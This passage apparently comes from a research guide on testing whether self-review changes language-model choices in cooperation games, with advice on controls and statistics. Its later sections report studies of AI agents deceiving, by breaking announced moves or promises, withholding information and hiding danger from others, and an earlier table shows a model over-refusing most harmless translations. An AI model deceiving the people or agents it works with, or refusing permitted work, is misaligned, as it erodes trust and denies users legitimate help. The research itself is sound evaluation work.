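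The agents received the statement before they acted, as they did with Akata and colleagues' prediction. Curvo and colleagues describe one exchange that is closer to a review. A GPT-4o mini agent caught 20 tons in the first month. A DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out that the lake couldn't recover if everybody increased their catch, and the first agent agreed to take 10 tons if the others did too. When four DeepSeek-V3 agents shared the lake with one GPT-4o mini agent, the lake lasted 12 months in every run. The argument came from another model, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o mini would have produced it when reviewing its own decision.

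Universalization also does not protect a group against a player who ignores it. In a test without the universalization statement, Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to an established group of GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

### Fairness as an instruction

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) strongly influenced research on giving language models a moral standard to check against. The researchers put the instruction in the question, and in a longer version had the model write about how to avoid bias before it answered. Despite the paper's title, the model had no first answer to correct.

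In one test, Ganguli and colleagues told models about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, then asked which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, asking for an unbiased answer reduced the bias score by about 43%, and also asking for written reasoning reduced it by about 84%. Only models with at least 22 billion parameters could reduce their bias when asked. The prompts never defined bias, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about it in training.

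The same kind of instruction could make a model overcorrect. In a test on admissions to a law class, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. After an instruction to ignore race and some reasoning about fairness, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student.

In a third test, the model filled in pronouns for people in various occupations. Ganguli and colleagues could make its choices almost independent of the real share of women in each job, or make them match that share closely. They take no position on which is fairer. A developer who writes "check that your answer is fair" hasn't specified which of the two results the model should produce.

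### Reviewing for safety and bias

Liu and colleagues, whose review wordings for maths and medical questions appear earlier, also tested review after a first answer on a safety task. They collected 927 French sentences that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B had all translated, and counted it as a mistake to translate the 445 that contained offensive language. The repair rate is the share of offensive translations that the model rejects on review, and the harm rate is the share of harmless translations that it rejects.

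| Review request | GPT-4o-mini: repair / harm | Gemini: repair / harm | Llama: repair / harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe? Reply with the label | 29.3% / 0.1% | 17.5% / 0% | 34.7% / 64.3% |
| Safe or unsafe? Refuse, or repeat the answer | 75.8% / 2.2% | 13.2% / 0% | 88.9% / 75.1% |
| Give probabilities for refusing and repeating | 87.0% / 31.4% | 36.3% / 0% | 16.9% / 25.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's repair rate more than doubled from the first request to the second, although the two contain the same question and differ only in the reply options. Llama rejected most of the harmless translations under both requests, so the review did more harm than good for that model.

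Even GPT-4o-mini's good result depends on how common offensive requests are, and nearly half of the test sentences were offensive. With a repair rate of 75.8% and a harm rate of 2.2%, review would block more harmless translations than offensive ones if fewer than about 2.8% of translations were offensive. A developer might still accept that if letting an offensive translation through is worse than refusing a harmless one.

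To check whether the models needed to review an answer at all, Liu and colleagues also asked them to judge the French sentence alone. With the refuse-or-repeat wording, GPT-4o-mini caught 54.2% of the offensive sentences this way, compared with 75.8% when it reviewed its translation. Gemini caught more from the sentence alone (36.9%) than on review (13.2%).

In its bias and politics tests, *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* had models label their earlier responses but not rewrite them. GPT-4o-mini recognised 77.0% of its gender-biased responses and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the unbiased ones. That would make a useful filter, but the experiment doesn't show that the model could write a less biased response, so these results are weaker than the title suggests.

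The labels also depended on the wording of the question. When Liu and colleagues asked whether a response about US policy was aligned with either main party, GPT-4o-mini labelled all of the partisan responses and 21.3% of the moderate ones as partisan. When they asked whether the response was moderate, it labelled only 1.0% of the partisan responses as partisan. The model seems to have agreed with whichever description the question mentioned, so developers should ask a review question both ways before trusting the answer.

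Some of the missed cases came from a disagreement about what counts as bias. Gemini's output justified calling a flight attendant "she" on the grounds that language mirrors reality. Liu and colleagues counted that as bias, but Ganguli and colleagues' model followed a similar rule when they told it to match employment figures.

### Whether the improvement lasts

Most of the evidence from inside the models suggests that a moral instruction just pushes a model towards inoffensive language while the instruction is present, rather than making it notice what is wrong with its answer.

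In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated moral instructions over several rounds. Performance levelled off after the first round on multiple-choice questions about social bias, and after about six rounds when the task was to make text less toxic. They also measured how closely the internal activity of a small model, Zephyr-7B, resembled a pattern associated with non-toxic text. The resemblance stayed stable while the instructions were moral, which they call irreversibility. But when they inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activity shifted towards toxicity at once, despite the earlier moral rounds. A single fairness reminder therefore may not keep working throughout a long conversation.

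*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mechanism in six models. A self-correction prompt shifted the models' internal activity in a direction that resembled a steering vector, which researchers can add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Adding the prompt's shift directly could change behaviour more than the prompt itself did.

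A model can also improve its answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) cites evidence that models couldn't identify the stereotyped group or the less toxic output while correcting themselves. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models made poor use of outside feedback. A model's written criticism is therefore worth checking for accuracy separately from its revised answer.

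Longer reasoning doesn't reliably solve this. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that bias can build up as a model reasons, although switching reasoning off made performance worse. A prompt that targeted specific faults in the reasoning reduced bias, which supports telling the model what fault to look for rather than asking it to think more. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared answers to pairs of prompts designed to reveal unequal treatment. Reasoning removed some differences between the paired answers but created others that could be five times as large. Neither result comes from a prompted review, but both are reasons not to treat visible reasoning as a sign of fairness.

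### Whether a model can predict its own conduct

A review prompt can also include a question about a hypothetical case, such as whether the model would still contribute if the other players had kept their points. The answer is useful only if the model can predict its own behaviour.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested this with nine types of question in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In one, they ran a model several times on a prompt and on an edited version, recorded whether its usual answer changed, and separately asked the model whether the edit would change it. A model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases could score 95% by always saying no. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured skill as the improvement over a simple rule based on the overall pattern, without information about the individual case.

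The 18 ranked models had some skill at predicting their own behaviour but were far from perfect. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem, and both predicted that adding a short misleading statement wouldn't change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. More capable models weren't consistently better at these predictions.

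Training made three open-weight models better at predicting their own behaviour, but a model had no consistent advantage in predicting itself. A trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could. The benchmark includes no strategic games, so its scores don't carry over directly to decisions about cooperation. Still, a developer who wants to know what an agent would do after a betrayal is better off running that situation several times than asking the agent.

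This also matters for predict-then-choose prompts. An agent that plays against copies of itself has to predict its own behaviour to predict theirs, and it may be no better at this than another model would be.

### One decision, four standards

Suppose a model has contributed its 100 points in a single round of the four-player public goods game, and a developer asks it to review that choice. The table is an illustration based on the game's payoffs, not a record of a model's answers. In the table, fairness means equal payoffs for all players.

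| Standard in the review prompt | If the other three contribute | If the other three keep |
|---|---|---|
| Which choice earns you more points? | Keep (250 against 200) | Keep (100 against 50) |
| Predict the others' moves, then choose what earns you most | Keep (250 against 200) | Keep (100 against 50) |
| Which choice would be better if everyone made it? | Contribute (200 each against 100) | Contribute (200 each against 100) |
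| Which choice makes the payoffs more equal? | Contribute (everyone gets 200) | Keep (everyone gets 100) |

Predicting the other players' moves changes how many points the model expects but not which choice earns more. The prediction would matter to the choice in Battle of the Sexes, or in a repeated game where contributing now could affect what the others do later.

Under the equality standard, the model's answer depends on what it predicts the other players will do. If two of the others contribute and one keeps, contributing leaves three pairs of players with unequal payoffs, while keeping leaves four. If only one of the others contributes, the numbers are reversed. A model that follows this standard therefore does what it expects most of the other players to do, and a wrong prediction leads it to the wrong choice. A safety check is irrelevant here unless the group project could hurt someone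 outside the game.

The universalization standard has the opposite weakness. It calls for contributing even when the model correctly predicts that the other three will keep their points, which leaves it with 50 points while each of them gets 150. A developer who wants the model to cooperate without accepting that loss could ask it to contribute only if it predicts that at least two others will. Contributing would still leave the model with 50 fewer points than keeping. But if its prediction is right, it ends with at least 150 points when it contributes, and with at least the 100 it started with when it keeps.

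## Testing whether self-review caused the change

A model that changes its choice after a review prompt might have done so for reasons other than the review. Its answers vary at random, a second question can imply that the first answer was wrong, and any extra text in the conversation can affect the next answer. To measure the effect of the review itself, an evaluator has to vary the second question and compare the results.

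### Before the first run

The evaluator should choose the standard for judging decisions before collecting any answers. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the same switch from contributing resources to keeping them as either a success or a failure.

The evaluator can save each first answer with the conversation that led to it, then continue separate copies of that conversation. One copy gets the review prompt and the others get something else, so any difference between them must come from what happened after the first answer.

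The order and labels of the options should vary randomly between trials but stay fixed within each trial. If contributing is always Option A, as it was in Li and Shirado's game, a model's tendency to switch to B looks like a loss of generosity.

### Four conditions to compare

| Condition | What follows the first answer | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No second question | Nothing | The starting rate |
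| Plain repeat | The same question | The effect of being asked again |
| Neutral task | An unrelated task as long as the review, then the question | The effect of extra text and computation |
| Review | The review prompt, then the question | The effect of all of these plus the review |

The neutral task serves as a placebo. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an experiment with people, participants who did no reflection exercise watched an irrelevant seven-minute video before their group discussion, so that the delay was similar for everyone. For a model, the neutral task could be summarising a passage unrelated to sharing or competing, such as one about volcanoes.

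The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small Qwen coding models up to eight retries whenever a program failed its tests. The table shows the percentage of 378 tasks that each model solved:

| What the model received for each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The original task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
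| Its failed program and a bare notice of failure | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Test output seems to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with starting again. It was also not measurably better than the bare notice. Verma found that models shown their failed program often wrote almost the same one again.

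In a game, asking a model for a new answer from the original prompt does not change its average rate of cooperation, because no test selects the successful attempts. It does show how often the model's answers differ by chance. If a model cooperates at random 80% of the time, two separate answers will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. To measure the effect of being asked again, researchers have to repeat the question without requesting a review, while keeping the first answer in the conversation.

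### Matching the cost

Whether review justifies the extra computation is a separate question. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared each method with a majority vote among separate answers that used the same number of tokens (short pieces of text), counting any critiques the method generated. In 36 comparisons on maths problems, using models of up to 7 billion parameters, no method was reliably better than the vote. Methods in which the model inspected its own output were reliably worse in ten comparisons, but only two of those results held after a correction for the number of comparisons. Stav and colleagues, who found gains from review, did not compare it with repeated sampling.

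Majority voting is a poor placebo for a game, however, because it favours whichever choice is already more common. If each answer has an 80% chance of being to cooperate, a majority vote among three independent answers will choose cooperation 89.6% of the time. The neutral task is therefore better for testing whether self-review caused the change, though the vote is the more useful comparison when deciding how to spend the budget.

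The evaluator should also log whether the review step ran. In Mirzaei's test, the smallest model marked all its first answers as correct, so Reflexion never triggered a retry and was equivalent to asking for a single answer.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A model plays 100 one-round games, and its first answer is to cooperate in 80 of them. The evaluator continues each saved conversation once with a plain repeat and once with a review prompt:

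| | Cooperate | Switched to defecting | Switched to cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 80 | | |
| After plain repeat | 65 | 18 | 3 |
| After review | 50 | 35 | 5 |

Cooperation falls by 30 points after review and by 15 when the model is merely asked again, so half of the drop comes from the second question and at most the other 15 points come from the review prompt. The neutral task would show how much of this remaining drop is due to the extra text. The text would account for none of it if 65 cooperators remained, as they do when the model is asked again, and for nearly all of it if only 52 remained.

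Review changed 40 answers, although the number of decisions to cooperate fell by only 30. It reversed 44% of decisions to cooperate (35 of 80) and 25% of decisions to defect (5 of 20). If cooperation is treated as the right answer, these correspond to the harm and repair rates. A prompt that just pushed the model to change its mind would produce similar rates in both directions. Twenty initial decisions to defect are too few to measure the second rate well, so the evaluator should run more games until there are enough initial decisions of both kinds.

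To test the remaining 15 points, the evaluator pairs the two answers that grew out of each first answer:

| | Cooperates after review | Defects after review |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after plain repeat | 45 | 20 |
| Defects after plain repeat | 5 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the 25 pairs that disagree. If review did nothing beyond the repeat, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split of 20 to 5, or one more lopsided, would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. With b and c as the two kinds of disagreement, a quick approximation is:

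(b − c)² / (b + c) = 15² / 25 = 9

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

A test that treats the two sets of answers as independent uses only the totals, 65 out of 100 and 50 out of 100. It gives a p-value of about 0.03 and a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.5 to 28.5 percentage points. Keeping the answers paired narrows the interval to 5.7 to 24.3 points. Mirzaei estimates that ignoring the pairs in maths tests reduces precision by a similar factor, roughly √2.

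The totals alone aren't enough for McNemar's test, because different splits of the disagreements can produce the same totals. If the disagreements had split 40 to 25, the totals would still be 65 and 50, but the test would give a probability of about 8%.

Comparing the first answers with the reviewed ones doesn't show that self-review caused the change, even if the result is very unlikely to be chance. Of the answers that switched, 35 went in one direction and 5 in the other, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 700,000 tests. This shows that the answers changed, but many also changed when the question was simply repeated.

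### How little five runs can establish

Some experiments on strategic agents, including the test of Reflective Hypothetical Mind, run each game only five times. Even if all five pairs changed in the same direction, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, so five pairs cannot reach significance at the 5% level. A model that cooperates in four of five runs could have a true cooperation rate from about 38% to 96%.

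The evaluator should compare whole games, because the choices within a game aren't independent. Five games of 16 rounds contain 80 choices, but one betrayal in round 2 can determine the next 14. Making the games longer therefore doesn't add independent observations.

Running one review prompt many times shows the effect of that prompt, which may differ from the effect of review in general. If the evaluator tests six wordings and treats each as one observation, all six must shift choices in the same direction for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The same applies to models. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested models in a game where only one agent knew about a deadly room. That agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and in all runs with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Rates also varied widely among models from the same developer, from 59% to 100% for Claude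 models and from 6% to 90% for GPT models.

The choice of opponent also limits what a test of self-review can detect. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026), models played a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round with copies of themselves, so a review step could not raise their cooperation there. Against a program that always defected, most of the models tested cooperated in only about a tenth of rounds, so a review step could lower their cooperation only slightly.

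### When only the format improves

Suppose a model's first answer runs out of space before it names an option, and its revised answer ends with a clear A. A scoring program that marks unreadable answers as wrong may record a correction, although the model might have favoured A all along. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent gain from self-review comes from this kind of repair. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

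total change = changed content + recovered answers − lost answers

The "changed content" category includes only questions where the program could read both the first answer and the revision. An answer counts as recovered if the first answer was unreadable and the revision was correct, and as lost if the first answer was correct and the revision was unreadable.

The main study covered 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B. These examples are in percentage points and include rounding:

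| Model and questions | Total change | Changed content | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, academic multiple choice | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, competition maths | +10.3 | 0 | +10.2 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, academic multiple choice | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, academic multiple choice | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, short trivia answers | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

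The 2B model's score rose by 8 points after review, even though review turned more of its readable answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Trivia was an exception, where the small gain came almost entirely from changed answers. The wording of the review prompt mattered mainly through its effect on format. When Chen and colleagues invited the 4B model to rework every multiple-choice option, the net effect of format fell from +10.5 points to −1.0, while the content effect stayed at zero.

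When a readable answer replaces an unreadable one, the model may also have changed its mind. To check, the researchers kept the reasoning the model had already written, before and after review, and forced it to finish each time with a valid answer. In the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this moved the result 55% to 85% of the way from the total change to the content change. The 9B model's gain on multiple-choice questions fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, which is still above the content change of 0.7. Some of the revisions that replaced unreadable answers may have been real corrections, or the forced ending may itself have prompted a new answer.

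Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Hy3 gained 27.5 points on the multiple-choice questions, and its measured content effect was zero. But the program could read both answers on only 51% of those questions, so the content effect on the rest is unknown.

The study also shows why large samples of answers can't make up for a small sample of models. The 0.8B and 2B models changed readable answers far more often than the 4B and 9B models, and an analysis of 3,815 pairs of answers put the probability of this happening by chance below one in ten million. But four models can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a test that treats each model as one observation can't give a probability below one third.

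In a game, an evaluator should record unreadable replies separately from decisions to cooperate or defect. If the evaluation code counts unreadable replies as defections, a review step that only fixes formatting will seem to make the model more cooperative.

### Altering a famous game

Even if a well-controlled experiment shows that review reduces cooperation, it doesn't show that the model reasoned about the payoffs. Review may instead have led it to recall that textbook players defect. Georgousis and colleagues tested for this kind of recall by changing the names and the payoffs of familiar games separately, but they didn't test the effect of review.

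One version of the prisoner's dilemma renamed the options "stag" and "hare" but kept the payoffs. The stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent. Another version kept the original names but used stag hunt payoffs, so betraying a cooperator earned 4 points and mutual cooperation earned 6. Many models cooperated more, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often remained cautious.

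A model may defect in the altered game out of caution, so defection doesn't prove recall. If q is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 6q + (1 − q) on average and defecting earns 4q + 2(1 − q). Cooperating is better only when q is above one third, so a model that distrusts the other player enough to put q below that has a good reason to defect.

The altered version of rock-paper-scissors shows why the evaluator has to solve the new game before judging the model. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes when rock meets paper. The equilibrium is then to play rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, which favours the one move that the tripled stakes don't involve. Yet they treat a shift towards the moves with higher rewards as a sign of adaptation. Many models kept playing each move about a third of the time. The experiment used only five repetitions of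 each game, or two for players that took a majority vote among samples, so its design is more useful than its ranking of models.

Changing the multiplier in the four-player public goods game would make it a better test of self-review. If the evaluator multiplies contributions by five instead of two, a player who puts in 100 points gets 125 back, so contributing is best for the player as well as the group. The evaluator can then compare asking for a review with simply repeating the question in both versions of the game. If review lowers contributions when the multiplier is two and raises them when it is five, the model's choices are following the payoffs. If review lowers contributions in both versions, the model may be repeating the standard argument for free-riding.

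Experimenters should vary the story around the game separately. Lorè and Heydari ran each of four games 300 times in each of five social settings. When the players were friends, GPT-4 always cooperated, whatever the payoffs. In the other settings, it mostly cooperated in two of the games and defected in the other two. A test that used only the friendly setting would not have shown that the payoffs affected its choices.

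### When the test shapes the deception

A further problem with tests of honesty is that the procedure can determine what kind of deception appears. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a private plan, announced a move and then made one. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already planned over 90% of these breaks in private. This is harder to interpret as calculated lying because every agent had to announce something, so an agent that wanted to hide its intentions couldn't stay silent.

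The same team made communication optional in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources to keep a settlement alive. Each had a one-sentence goal, and the prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. The agents still wrote private plans, which a model compared with their behaviour:

| Goals of the four agents | Deceptive messages | Rounds with planned deception | Rounds with unplanned deception |
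|---|---|---|---|
| All want the settlement to survive | 28.7% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| All want the most resources | 21.7% | 24.7% | 6.2% |

In 93% of the rounds where competitive agents planned deception, they sent no deceptive message. They planned to withhold information, then stayed silent or told only part of the truth. An evaluator who checked only the messages would have missed nearly all of the planned deception.

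The definitions are broad, which may inflate the rates. Passing on a true report about a region the agent hadn't visited counted as fabrication, and many people wouldn't call silence deception when nobody has asked a question. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a longer account of the experiment, gives three possible reasons for the contrast with the earlier games: the compulsory announcement, the explicit payoffs and the names of the stages, such as "plan". Because the models and the measure of deception also differed, the results only suggest that the protocol affects planned deception, and they can't show which part of it does.

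Other papers also suggest that a model's deception can depend on what it is told. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game misstated their next move in 44% of declarations without permission to lie and 65% with it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a well-known test in which GPT-4 played an investment manager with an insider tip. It argues that the result can't show that the model originated the role and the objective behind the deception, because the scenario supplied both.

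An evaluator who adds review to an experiment like Ying and colleagues' bidding contest should therefore change one feature of the protocol at a time. One version could let bidders decline to state a timetable, and another could drop the instruction to maximise utility. If false promises increase after review only when bidders must state a timetable, the increase depends on that requirement as well as on the review.

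### Whether the written critique explains the revision

A critique written during review is more text from the same model, and it may leave out what changed the choice even though it reads like an explanation of the revised answer. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models broke 56.6% of the promises the experimenters had assigned them. Another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that, for most of the nine models, the reasoning usually didn't acknowledge breaking the promise. The models may have paid little attention to promises they hadn't made themselves, but a reader looking for signs of deception in their reasoning would have found few.

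A model's reports can also be less accurate than the information it uses internally. In *Broken Links Between Observations, Beliefs, and Actions*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu examined the internal activity of open-weight models playing games with hidden information. The models' internal estimates of the hidden state were substantially more accurate than their verbal reports.

The direct way to test a critique is to change it and see whether the revised answer changes too. Suppose a model first contributes, then writes that contributing leaves it 50 points worse off, and switches to keeping. The evaluator can return to the saved first answer and replace the critique with one of the following, keeping the length about the same:

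| Replacement critique | What a switch to keeping would suggest |
|---|---|
| "All four players do better if everyone contributes" | The model didn't need the original argument |
| A critique of an unrelated decision | Having any critique may be enough |
| "This answer may need another look" | A general hint of a fault may be enough |

Each replacement needs many runs and a control in which the original critique is reinserted unchanged. If the model keeps its points as often with every replacement as with the original, the original argument probably had little to do with the switch. If it contributes after reading the opposite argument, the text of the critique influences the choice. Even then, the model may have written the original critique because it was already leaning towards keeping its points.

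*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) tested a similar swap in training. Models trained on the same answers with relevant, irrelevant or generic critiques scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% on school maths. The model had scored 85.3% before this training and seems to have had little room to improve, so the similar scores don't show that the critiques' content was unimportant. For the same reason, an evaluator testing self-review should choose a game in which the rate of the model's choices can still rise or fall.

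A revised answer can also improve without following the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes tests that kept the first answer and the revising model fixed while replacing a small critic with a larger one. A separate judge scored whether each revision acted on the critique or made unrelated edits. With larger critics, revisions didn't reliably follow the critique more closely or improve more. When a task has only two options, a move could easily match the critique by coincidence, so the evaluator has to compare how often the model makes that move with and without the critique.
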